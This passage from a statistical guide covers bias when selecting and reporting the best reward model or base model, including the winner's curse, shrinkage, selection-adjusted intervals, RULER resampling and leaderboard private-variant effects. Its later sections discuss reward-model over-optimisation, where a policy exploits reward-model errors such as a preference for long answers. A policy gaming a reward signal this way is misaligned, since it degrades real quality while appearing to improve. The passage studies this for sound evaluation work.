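The learning rate and the number of passes through the data can matter more than the base. Malik and colleagues tried nine combinations of these settings with the same Tulu base and data, and the average score ranged from 49.8 to 63.5. The best settings for one base may be poor for another, so training every base with identical settings is not a fair comparison.

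It is fairer to give each base the same number of trials and let each use its own best settings, as Ahrabian and colleagues did with their ten learning rates. If one base gets 20 trials and another gets two, the first has more chances at a high score, even if the bases are equally good. The lab should choose the settings on separate validation pairs and keep the test items for comparing the bases.

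Malik and colleagues did not tune their base models equally. They ran most of their early hyperparameter searches on the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B, and they report the best score for each base across settings and seeds. The Tulu model still scored 4.6 points below Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so its extra tuning cannot explain Llama's lead. But a slightly luckier seed or a better learning rate could easily reverse the half-point difference between Llama and Qwen.

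### A procedure for a limited budget

The lab should fix its training method and preference data before comparing bases. It can then make a shortlist using model size and published scores for coding, instruction following and safety. The shortlist should be generous. If predictions from these figures have a correlation of 0.8 with the real scores, a shortlist of eight out of 40 will contain the best base about nine times in ten. At least one base should share the policy's lineage, because Malik and colleagues saw losses with mismatched reward models.

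Next, the lab can train each shortlisted base on part of the data, trying the same number of learning rates for each. It should drop only bases that are far behind in these short runs, because the order may change with the full dataset, as it did for Llama and Qwen. Smaller versions of the same models are also an imperfect guide. In Ahrabian and colleagues' regression results, Qwen2.5 3B beat Gemma 2 2B by 2.8 points, but Gemma 2 9B beat Qwen2.5 7B by 1.6.

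The finalists then need full training runs with several new seeds, much as successive halving gives more items to the surviving candidates. The seeds should be new because the best of several trial runs probably owes part of its score to luck. For example, trying eight bases with four learning rates each takes 32 short runs, and training three finalists with six seeds each takes 18 full runs. If τ is 1.5 points, this last stage can choose among the finalists with δ of about 1.7 points and α = 5%, not counting the risk that the short runs eliminated the best base. The extra reward models can also be used together. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining the scores of five reward models worked better than using one, though a policy could still exploit errors that all five shared.

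Finally, the lab should check the finalists' values separately from their accuracy. Scoring 263 words on 54 prompts, as Christian and colleagues did, requires about 14,000 scores per reward model and no human labels. The lab can add pairs of longer responses that are equally good but express different priorities, such as one that encourages independence and one that suggests asking friends for help. It should run these checks on fully trained reward models, because short runs can exaggerate differences that more preference data would reduce. If two finalists are within δ of each other in accuracy, the lab can choose the one whose preferences better suit the policy it wants to train.

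## Why the winner's measured score is too high

Once a lab has picked a reward model or a base model, it usually wants to report how good its choice is. The score that won the comparison tends to be too high, because a candidate with a lucky score is more likely to win. In the running example, B won with 76.8% although its true accuracy is 75%. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse.

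### The bias when all candidates are equally good

Suppose all eight candidates have a true accuracy of 75%, and the lab runs 1,000 separate items on each. Each measured score is then

75 + 1.37 × Z,

where 1.37 points is the standard error and Z is approximately a standard normal variable, drawn separately for each candidate. The lab picks the candidate with the highest Z. A single Z averages zero, but the highest of eight averages 1.42. The winner's score is therefore too high by 1.42 × 1.37 on average, or about 2 points. The lab would report about 77% for a reward model that is no better than the seven it rejected.

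The winner's measured score is too low only if all eight Zs are negative, which has a probability of 1/2⁸, or 1 in 256.

James Smith and Robert Winkler made the general argument in 2006 and called the effect the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that works for any true scores. The winner's measured score is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate, and its true score is no higher. So the winner's error, its measured score minus its true score, is at least as large as the best candidate's error. The best candidate's error averages zero, because which candidate is truly best doesn't depend on the measured scores. So the winner's error must average zero or more. The proof assumes only that each candidate's measured score is right on average before the lab makes its choice.

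### What makes the bias larger or smaller

For k equally good candidates, the bias is the standard error times the expected maximum of k standard normal variables. The table gives the bias in points at 75% accuracy.

| Candidates | Expected maximum | 250 items each | 1,000 items each | 4,000 items each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
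| 27 | 2.00 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 160 | 2.67 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, less than doubling from eight candidates to 160. But under a fixed budget, every extra candidate also leaves fewer items for the others. If a lab divides 8,000 items equally, the bias is 0.4 points with two candidates, 1.9 with eight and 5.7 with 32.

Real differences between candidates reduce the bias, because the best one can then win without much luck. Smith and Winkler simulated three candidates, with the same gap between first and second as between second and third. An error in the simulation made their original figures too low. The table uses the corrected figures from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), converted to points for a standard error of 1.37.

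| Gap (standard errors) | Gap (points) | Best candidate wins | Bias (standard errors) | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.1 |

The eight candidates in the running example lie between these extremes. A, B and C are close together and the rest are too weak to win often, so the bias is about 0.9 points when each candidate is evaluated on 1,000 items.

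Testing all candidates on the same items also helps, because only the part of the error that differs between candidates causes the bias. If any two candidates' scores have a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by

√(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.5, the 2-point bias falls to 1.4 points. If each label can be used to score all eight candidates, the lab can run all 8,000 items on each candidate, and the bias falls to about half a point.

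The lab needs the correlation for the score it uses to rank candidates, which can be very different from the correlation across all items. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) compared five fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model on 14,042 general-knowledge questions and 1,319 mathematics problems. The typical correlation between two versions was about 0.9 across all questions, but 0.46 for the plain average of the two benchmark scores. The smaller mathematics benchmark, on which the versions agreed much less, contributed 91% of the noise in that average. With eight candidates and a standard error of 1.37 points, a correlation of 0.9 gives a bias of 0.6 points, while 0.46 gives 1.4. The correlation also depends on what the lab treats as random. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects from the general-knowledge test instead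 of single questions, the correlation for the average rose to 0.92.

### Quality, proxy error and noise

A lab cares about a candidate's true benchmark score only because it should reflect quality, such as how good a policy the reward model would train. If both are on the same scale, the measured score has three parts:

measured score = quality + proxy error + sampling noise.

Proxy error arises when a benchmark rewards or penalises traits unrelated to quality. For example, a reward model that favours long answers scores higher if the benchmark's correct responses happen to be long.

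Suppose the three parts are independent and normally distributed across candidates, with standard deviations of 3, 2 and 1.4 points. The first two figures are invented, and the third is roughly the standard error with 1,000 items. The variances add up to 9 + 4 + 1.96 = 14.96, so measured scores have a standard deviation of 3.87 points. The highest of eight scores is on average 1.42 standard deviations, or 5.5 points, above the mean.

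When the parts are independent and normal, each contributes to a candidate's expected lead in proportion to its share of the variance. Quality has 9/14.96 of the variance, or 60%, so it contributes 3.3 of the 5.5 points. The winner's quality therefore falls short of its measured advantage by

1.42 × (4 + 1.96) / 3.87,

or about 2.2 points. The table shows how this changes with more items.

| Items per candidate | Winner's measured advantage | From quality | From proxy error | From noise |
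|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.51 | 3.31 | 1.47 | 0.72 |
| 4,000 | 5.23 | 3.49 | 1.55 | 0.19 |
| Unlimited | 5.13 | 3.55 | 1.58 | 0 |

Even with unlimited items, the winner's quality is about 1.6 points below its measured score. Proxy error contributes slightly more to this gap as the noise disappears, because the lab gets better at finding whatever the benchmark rewards, including the wrong things. Unlimited testing improves the winner's quality by only a quarter of a point.

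In this model, the fraction of the winner's lead that does not come from quality is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between measured score and quality. Here r is 0.78, so the fraction is 40%. If r were 0.21, as in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs without the worst reward model, the fraction would be 96%.

### When a few errors are very large

The calculation assumes a normal distribution, under which extreme errors are very rare. Suppose instead that one candidate in 100 had seen the benchmark's items during training and scored 20 points too high. Such a candidate would nearly always win, although its quality would usually be average. A list of eight candidates seldom includes one, and the winner's quality is still about 3 points above average. A list of 160 usually includes one, which makes the lab's choice worse than with eight. The winner's quality is then only about 2 points above average,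 whereas without contamination it would have been about 6.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a limiting version of this result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The paper assumes that an option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and examines the average true value of options that score above a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail compared with the true value, this average approaches the average for all options as the threshold rises. An extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error, so selecting for it achieves almost nothing. If the error has a very light tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value above the threshold grows without limit.

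Both results require the error to be independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues think probably doesn't hold for real reward models. A lab choosing among eight candidates is also far from the limit these results describe. Still, an unusually high score is a reason to check for contamination or a formatting trick before trusting it.

### Evidence from self-improvement loops

The clearest measurements of the bias come from systems that repeatedly select their own improvements. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite the instructions they used for classifying questions, sorting banking requests and solving mathematics problems. In each generation, a model proposed four rewrites, and the loop tested them on a small selection set and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction. Hu and Tang reused the same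 selection items in every generation and measured real accuracy on 600 other items.

One study, with a design fixed in advance, used eight runs for each of four combinations of model and task. With 16 selection items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the 600 held-out ones. With 256 selection items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. This is roughly the reduction the theory predicts, since using 16 times as many items should divide the standard error by four. On the banking task with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

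The formula for a single choice applies to the first generation of these loops, but not to the whole run, because the loops made many choices with the same items. Hu and Tang used a version that allows for real differences between rewrites and for errors common to all of them. For changes accepted in the first generation, it predicted that the measured gain would be too high by 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points with 16, 64 and 256 items. The actual averages were 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1. Agreement was much worse for individual tasks. On the banking task with 16 items, the formula predicted 7.0 points and the actual figure was 12.9.

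The bias can be large even with only one new candidate, if the lab adopts it only when it beats the current reward model. Suppose a new version is worse by one standard error of the difference, which is 1.9 points when each model is scored on its own 1,000 items. It will still score higher about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured difference is off by an average of 1.53 standard errors, or 2.9 points, so the version appears 1.0 point better on average. This bias matters most when most new versions are harmful, as the rewrites in the experiment were after the first generation.

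Hu and Tang found the same bias in GEPA, a published tool that improves prompts by trial and error. They started it from one of its own best programs and gave it 16 validation items. Measured by its validation scores, it gained 25 points on both question classification and banking requests, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. A lab that keeps adjusting its reward model's training data and testing each version on the same benchmark is running a similar loop, though usually with more items.

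### When fresh data repeats the error

Testing the winner on new items removes the bias from sampling noise, because luck on the old items does not carry over, but it does not remove a systematic error that favours the winner. In the earlier split with 1,000 items, new items from the same benchmark would on average remove the 0.72 points due to noise and leave the 1.47 points due to proxy error.

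Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how severe the remaining error can be when a decision-maker uses a statistical model to predict the results of options. In a simplified version of their example, the decision-maker chooses a dose between 0 and 1. The benefit rises linearly until the dose reaches 0.99, then drops quickly to zero at a dose of 1. The decision-maker fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data. The line is accurate almost everywhere, with a typical error of about 6% of the maximum benefit. Its prediction is highest at a dose of 1, where it predicts 99.5% of the maximum benefit, but the real benefit is zero.

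Splitting the data does not help, because the error comes from the shape of the model, a problem called misspecification. A second sample produces the same line and so confirms the mistaken prediction. Bastani and colleagues show that regularisation, which pulls a model's estimates towards simple values to prevent overfitting, can cause a similar bias even when the model could represent the truth.

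In a simulation of assigning refugees to cities, no assignment could improve employment over random placement, yet the standard evaluation methods showed gains of around 60%. This problem does not arise when the decision-maker chooses from a finite list and measures each option with an unbiased average, as a lab does when it scores its candidates with reliable labels.

In the earlier example, an automatic judge that overlooked fluent mistakes put B ahead of A. If the lab tests B on fresh prompts with the same judge, B will score too high again, and the close agreement between the two results would show only that the judge is consistent. A different judge may share the weakness, especially if its developers trained it on similar data.

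### The best of many private variants

The number of candidates in the formula includes those that only the developer has seen. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. The site let developers test several variants and publish only their preferred result. A published score might therefore be the highest of 27, and readers could not distinguish it from a score obtained in one attempt.

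To test the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models scored in between. Each score had an uncertainty of about ±21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, so noise alone could easily produce the 17-point difference. Publishing the better of two identical copies would raise the published score by about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would raise it by about 22.

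They also simulated larger numbers of variants, but the paper's results are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena, which runs the site, replied that such figures depended on an arbitrary choice of variance. Its own simulation of 50 variants with 3,000 votes found a gain of only about 11 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note with the reply, adds that the original simulation mixed sampling noise with real differences between variants. Finding the variant that is really best is a legitimate use of a leaderboard.

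That criticism is fair, but it does not remove the bias. Using the same formula, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimated a gain of 32 to 56 points from 27 variants on a sample of 4,676 Arena matches, depending on the evaluation setup. Much of the disagreement comes from the standard error, which depends on the number of votes per model. A gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5 points, less than half that of the Aya scores.

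Arena also pointed out that new votes keep arriving after a model's release. If a score weights old and new votes equally, the remaining bias is proportional to the share of old votes. With 3,000 old votes from private testing and 3,000 new ones, half the bias would remain. Under Arena's policy as of April 2026, a model tested before release keeps a preliminary score until it has enough new votes.

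A fixed reward-model benchmark has no such protection, because its items never change. On RewardBench 2, a typical score has a standard error of about one point. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 and releases the highest-scoring one, its score will be about 1.4 points too high on average. That is as large as the gap between eighth and fifteenth place in Malik and colleagues' table. If a lab compares this reward model with one it trained in a single attempt, selection will have inflated only the first model's score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the bias in the top score at 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 language-model benchmarks.

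### A correct choice with an inflated score

An inflated score does not mean that the lab picked the wrong candidate. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect the two with a simple identity:

winner's measured score − winner's true score = (winner's measured score − best true score) + regret.

Regret is another name for the winner's gap. When B wins with a measured score of 76.8%, that score is 1.8 points above B's true accuracy of 75%. Of those 1.8 points, 0.8 is the amount by which B's score exceeds A's true accuracy of 76%, and the other 1.0 is the accuracy the lab loses by choosing B instead of A.

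With 1,000 separate items per candidate, the lab in the example picks A about 64% of the time. When it does, A's score is about 0.6 points too high on average, even though A is the correct choice. When another candidate wins, its score is about 1.5 points too high. Over all outcomes, the average bias is 0.9 points and the average regret is 0.5 points.

The bias can also grow as the risk of a bad choice shrinks. If all eight candidates are equally good, the lab cannot make a bad choice, but the bias is at its largest. In one of Hu and Tang's GEPA experiments, the selected programs improved real accuracy at question classification by 18.5 points with 16 validation items and by 19.0 with 256. The measured gain, however, was 26.5 points too high with 16 items and 1.9 points too low with 256. A lab that needs only a good reward model might therefore be content with the smaller set, but it could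 not report the winner's measured score as a reliable estimate.

### What happens when a policy trains on the winner

The winner's curse inflates the chosen reward model's measured score without changing the model. Over-optimisation is a separate problem that begins after the choice, when a policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes and becomes worse as a result. It can happen even if the lab picked the best candidate and measured it perfectly.

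The standard early experiment is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). It used one fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences. It then optimised policies against the proxies, with best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. As a policy's response probabilities moved further from their starting point, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the gold score first rose and later fell.

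The underlying mechanism resembles the winner's curse, with responses taking the place of candidates. A response can get a high reward because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and optimisation favours both. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, make the comparison explicit by treating training as a choice among many normally distributed rewards, guided by noisy comparisons. If the reward model learned from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL distance of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

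√min(log M, K).

Increasing K beyond about log M brings no more true improvement and risks over-optimisation. More preference data raises the limit very slowly. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases the achievable gain by only about 11%, ignoring constants. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

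Heavy-tailed errors would make the problem worse here too. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with such errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point and becoming no more useful. A penalty on KL divergence would not prevent this. In the two public reward models they examined, the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are too.

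If a reward model wins the comparison because it favours long answers, its score is inflated from the start, and the policy can then exploit the same preference during training. Testing the model on fresh items from that benchmark would not reveal the flaw.

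## Reporting the winner's quality without overstating it

The simplest way to get an unbiased score for the winner is to test it again on items that weren't used to choose it. If the lab has no budget left for that, it has to correct the existing score, and every correction relies on stronger assumptions.

### Held-out items

Suppose the lab in the running example sets aside 1,000 of its 8,000 judgments. It divides the other 7,000 equally among the eight candidates, then uses all 1,000 reserved judgments to evaluate the highest scorer. The held-out score is right on average whichever candidate won, as long as the lab draws the new items from the same source and fixes their number in advance. Its standard error is about 1.4 points.

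The reserve leaves fewer items for choosing.

| Items reserved | Items per candidate for choosing | Chance of picking A | Standard error of held-out score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 64% | no held-out score |
| 1,000 | 875 | 62% | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 750 | 59% | 1.0 |
| 4,000 | 500 | 54% | 0.7 |

Reserving 1,000 items lowers the chance of picking A by about two percentage points, and the average accuracy of the pick by only a few hundredths of a point. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, found a much larger loss in simulations based on a trial of job training at 13 sites. Choosing a site with half the data and estimating its benefit with the other half lowered the average benefit of the chosen site by more than 25%. That split set aside half the data at every site, including the sites not chosen, whereas a lab can wait until it knows the winner and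 then test only that model.

With ready-made preference pairs, the lab would instead hold back 1,000 labelled pairs. It should look only at the winner's score on them, even though scoring all eight candidates would take almost no extra compute. If it looks at all eight scores and changes its mind, it has used the held-out pairs for selection.

Other kinds of reuse also reintroduce the bias. If the winner's held-out score is disappointing, the lab might also test the runner-up on 1,000 new items and adopt whichever did better. If the two are equally good, the reported score will be about 0.8 points too high on average. The lab might instead publish a score only if it reaches 75%. A candidate whose true accuracy is exactly 75% will pass half the time, and its published score will then be 1.1 points too high on average. Pooling the new results with the winner's old ones would keep part of the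 original bias. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, call it "double dipping" to choose a question and answer it with the same data.

### Shrinkage towards the group mean

A lab that has already spent all its items on choosing can pull the winner's score towards the average of all the candidates. The usual formula assumes that the true scores follow a normal distribution with variance V, and that each measured score adds independent noise with variance s²:

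corrected score = group mean + V / (V + s²) × (measured score − group mean).

In the example, the true scores have a mean of 70 and a variance V of about 30, and measuring each candidate on 1,000 items gives a noise variance of about 1.9. The multiplier is 30/31.9, or 0.94, so the correction lowers a leader's measured score of 78% to about 77.5%. The lab does not know V, but can estimate it by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measured scores.

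If the assumed distribution is right, the lab needs no further correction for having picked the winner, because the formula gives the best estimate of each candidate's true score from the same data that determine which candidate won. Andrews and colleagues point out that this holds only on average over the assumed distribution. For a particular set of true scores, the corrected estimate can still be too high or too low.

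In the running example, shrinkage lowers B's estimate from 76.8% to 76.4%, still above its true accuracy of 75%. Over many repetitions, shrinkage would remove about 0.4 of the 0.9 points of average bias. The correction is too small because the variance of 30 comes mostly from the distance between A and weak candidates such as G and H, so the formula treats almost all of the leader's advantage as real. But B's close competitors were A and C, whose true scores are within a point of its own, so luck had a large effect on which of the three came first. Adding a ninth candidate with 40% accuracy would reduce the correction for B to about 0.15 points, even though that candidate would have no chance of winning.

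The lab could instead shrink B's score towards the mean of the top three. The three measured scores vary no more than they would from noise alone, so this correction would move B's score all the way to their mean, 75.8%. That is closer to the truth, but the mean also tends to be too high because the lab picked those three for their high scores.

Andrews and colleagues tested normal shrinkage on estimates of how much growing up in different US neighbourhoods raises later income. Shrinkage reduced the winner's curse but did not remove it. The share of 95% intervals that contained the true value ranged from 1% to just over 80% across 50 metropolitan areas, and tended to be lowest where the normal distribution fitted worst.

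### Intervals that allow for the selection

An ordinary 95% interval for the winner's true score is too optimistic because it is centred on an inflated score. If all eight candidates are equally good, the interval contains the true score only about 82% of the time. The simplest fix is to extend each candidate's interval 2.73 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, so that the intervals cover all eight true scores at once with 95% probability. Since the winner is one of the eight, its interval then covers its true score at least 95% of the time.

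Simultaneous intervals reach their stated coverage on average over all outcomes, but not necessarily when the wrong candidate wins. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one good candidate and many equally poor ones. Simultaneous 90% intervals contained the winner's true score 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a poor candidate won. If the interval misses in such a case, a lab is wrong about both which candidate is best and how good its pick is. Neufeld and colleagues therefore favour conditional intervals, which keep their stated coverage for each candidate in the cases where that candidate wins.

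Andrews and colleagues construct a conditional interval for the winner's true score. B could win only by scoring above A's 75.9%, so the method treats B's score as a draw from a normal distribution with everything below 75.9% cut off. The interval contains the true scores for which B's observed 76.8% would not be surprisingly high or low under this truncated distribution. The same calculation gives B a median-unbiased estimate, one that is equally likely to be too high or too low, of 75.8%.

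The table gives 95% intervals for B's true accuracy, using the measured scores from the screening example and a standard error of 1.37 points for every candidate. In the last column, A's measured score is 76.7% instead of 75.9%.

| Method | A measures 75.9% | A measures 76.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | 74.1 to 79.5 | 74.1 to 79.5 |
| Simultaneous | 73.1 to 80.5 | 73.1 to 80.5 |
| Zoom correction | 73.1 to 80.3 | 73.1 to 80.3 |
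| Conditional | 68.9 to 79.4 | 8 to 77.9 |
| Hybrid | 72.2 to 79.4 | 72.1 to 78.0 |

When A is only 0.1 points behind, the conditional interval starts at an implausibly low 8%, because the method discards the information that would exclude such a score. If B's true score were far below A's measured 76.7%, B would almost never win, and when it did, its score would nearly always be just above 76.7%. Given that B won, its measured 76.8% is therefore about as consistent with a true score of 40% as with 60%. The median-unbiased estimate also becomes unstable and falls to 64%. Because near-ties can produce intervals of almost any length, the average length of a conditional interval is infinite.

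The hybrid method limits how wide the interval can get. It first builds a simultaneous interval with a very small error probability, 0.5% if the total is 5%. It then applies the conditional method, assuming that the true score lies inside that interval. The resulting interval can never be wider than the first, which here runs from 72.1% to 81.5%, but it is valid only on average over all possible winners. In the neighbourhood data, ordinary intervals were on average 1.1 percentile points of income wide, hybrid ones 3.6 and conditional ones 21.5. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid method unless there is a specific need for the conditional guarantee.

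The hybrid method's point estimate can still be poor. With A at 76.7%, the hybrid estimate for B is about 72%, close to the bottom of the interval. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) found that hybrid intervals vary a lot in length and get longer as the number of candidates grows. But *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) found them shorter on average than the 2022 paper's own intervals in every setting it simulated.

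*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) introduced the zoom correction. For each possible true score of the winner, the lab calculates which rivals would have been close enough to compete with it. The margin then mainly has to cover the errors of those competitors. It is 2.73 standard errors when all eight candidates are level and approaches 1.96 as the winner's lead grows. The method does not require normal errors or independent candidates, and the lab has no settings to choose. But in the example it hardly improves on the simultaneous interval, because too many candidates count as competitors. It would come close to the ordinary interval only if every rival trailed by about 17 points.

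A newer method changes the selection itself. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, pick the winner at random, with probability proportional to

exp(measured score / T).

The temperature T controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. To set T, the lab divides the largest average loss in measured score it will accept by the natural logarithm of the number of candidates. For a loss of at most half a point among eight candidates, T is 0.5 / ln 8, or 0.24 points. The lab would then still pick B about 98% of the time if A scored 75.9%, and about 60% of the time if A scored 76.7%.

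The draw helps because B no longer has to beat A to be chosen, so there is no sharp cutoff. In the near-tie, if the draw picked B, the conditional interval would start at about 68% instead of 8%. In one of Bakshi and colleagues' simulations, the older conditional intervals were nearly six times as long as theirs, and their random selection did almost as well as always taking the top scorer. The lab must draw only once, because the guarantee no longer holds if it repeats the draw until its favourite wins.

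Held-out items are still the better choice for a lab that can plan ahead. With 1,000 of them, the interval is about 5.4 points wide, compared with 7.2 for the hybrid interval when the lab spends all 8,000 items on choosing. The held-out calculation is also much easier to explain.

### Resampling the leaderboard

If all the candidates answered the same items, the lab can estimate the bias by repeating the selection on random samples of those items. Xu and colleagues do this with a procedure called RULER, which starts from a table with a row for each of N items and a column for each model.

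1. Draw m items at random with replacement, where m is N^0.9 rounded down. Keep each item's whole row, so that a hard item affects every model.
2. Rank the models by their scores on the drawn items.
3. For each place in the ranking, subtract the full-table score of the model that took it from that model's score on the drawn items.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, average the differences for each place, and multiply by √(m/N).
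5. Subtract the result from the original score of the model in that place.

With 500 items, each resample draws m = 268. An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500, but this would reproduce the gaps between models in the original table as if they were all real, when some are due to chance. Drawing fewer items makes the noise larger relative to those gaps, so nearly tied models swap ranks as often as they should. Multiplying the estimated bias by √(m/N) then rescales it to the full number of items.

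The same draws show how often each model takes each rank. RULER gives every model a range of ranks that covers at least 80% of its draws. It then goes down the leaderboard, adding models to a tier as long as all their ranges share at least one rank.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 models tied for first at 79.2%. RULER lowered both scores to 78.3% and put 13 models in the top tier. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed model in 26.4%. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than the 0.9-point adjustment.

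Across the 14 benchmarks in the audit, the adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench (988 tasks) to 3.86 points on LiveBench's 50 instruction-following tasks, and it exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. Twelve benchmarks, including WildBench, had more than one model in the top tier, so a small adjustment does not mean the leader is clearly best.

Xu and colleagues tested RULER by repeatedly ranking the models on half of each benchmark and scoring them on the other half. RULER reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the bias from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error of a single score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 because RULER doesn't remove ordinary noise.

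RULER can also correct too much. When two simulated models were 10 points apart on 500 items, the true bias was less than 0.01 points, but RULER subtracted about 0.18. The best value of m depends on how close the true scores are, which the lab does not know. The method also treats the recorded results as fixed, so it does not account for variation from generating new responses or repeating the judging.

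No correction is best for every purpose. Berman and colleagues compared several in simulated experiments. The uncorrected score did best when the options differed greatly, and resampling often had the smallest squared error when they differed moderately. When the options were similar, cross-fitting had the least bias. This method chooses a winner on one part of the data and scores it on the rest, then swaps the parts and averages the results. Reducing the bias usually made the estimates noisier, which matters to a lab checking whether a new reward model beats its current one. The hybrid intervals were wider than necessary.

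### Evaluating the whole procedure

Cross-fitting may choose B on one half of the items and A on the other. The average then describes how well the lab's way of choosing works, not how good either candidate is. That can be more useful for some decisions, such as when a lab plans to tune a new reward model every few months and wants to know what a given tuning budget will usually deliver.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method designed for this problem. After tuning, the lab freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of items that were not used in tuning. It randomly splits the pool in half ten times. In each split, the lab uses one half to set each candidate's weight and the other half to calculate the weighted average of the candidates' scores. The final estimate is the average over the ten splits. To get a confidence interval,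 the lab recalculates the estimate many times with random weights on the items, without repeating the tuning.

The proof covers only this last stage and treats the shortlist as fixed. It also requires weights that change smoothly with the scores, so it does not apply when a lab picks the top scorer. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, 95% intervals for the top scorer contained the true value 89.8% of the time when candidates were nearly tied, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for smooth weights.

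The smooth weights can change SIREN's estimate substantially. In the main experiments, each weight is proportional to exp(score/τ), with τ = 1 and scores between 0 and 1. If the measured scores in the running example equalled the true ones, A's weight would be 13% and H's 11%. SIREN's estimate would then be about 70.3%, close to the plain average of the eight candidates, while a lab that takes the top scorer gets about 75.5% on average. With τ = 0.01, the weighted average would also be about 75.5%.

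Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 language models on mathematics and law questions. The top scorer's measured accuracy was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value for SIREN's weighted rule, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Much of that difference comes from comparing two different rules. When they compared each estimate with fresh data for its own rule, the average errors were 0.22 points for the top scorer and 0.24 for SIREN. A lab should therefore use SIREN only if SIREN's weights match how the lab will choose.

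### Scores from adaptive tests

Adaptive testing adds a bias in the opposite direction. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that many common procedures bias each candidate's average score downward. A candidate with a lucky start gets more items, which pull its average back towards its true value. A candidate with an unlucky start gets few or no further items, so its average stays too low.

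Suppose a candidate with a true accuracy of 74% is tested on 333 items, and gets 667 more only if it has scored above 74% so far. After the first batch, its score is off by 1.9 points on average. If the score is too high, the new items reduce the average error to about 0.6 points, but if it is too low, testing stops and the average error stays at 1.9 points. Averaged over both cases, the final score is about 0.6 points too low.

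The proof needs two conditions. All else being equal, a higher score must never make a candidate less likely to get the next item, and if a candidate does not get the next item, its results must not affect which other candidate does. Nie and colleagues show that always testing the current leader meets these conditions, as does a method of the same type as UCB-E. The bias is zero only if the number of items a candidate gets does not depend on its own results.

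Adaptive testing then biases every candidate's average downward, while picking the highest biases the winner's upward, and the lab cannot assume that the two biases cancel. Eliminated candidates' averages are also too low, so a table of final scores from successive halving tends to exaggerate how far they trail the winner. The conditional and hybrid intervals above do not correct these biases, because they assume that each candidate's number of items was fixed in advance.

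The easiest solution is to score the winner on a fixed number of held-out items. If the lab also wants fair scores for some of the losers, it can test each on a fixed number of new items. Nie and colleagues offer a likelihood estimate that accounts for how earlier results influenced later tests. It reduced the bias in their experiments, but to use it the lab would have to model its selection rule precisely.

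### The error that remains

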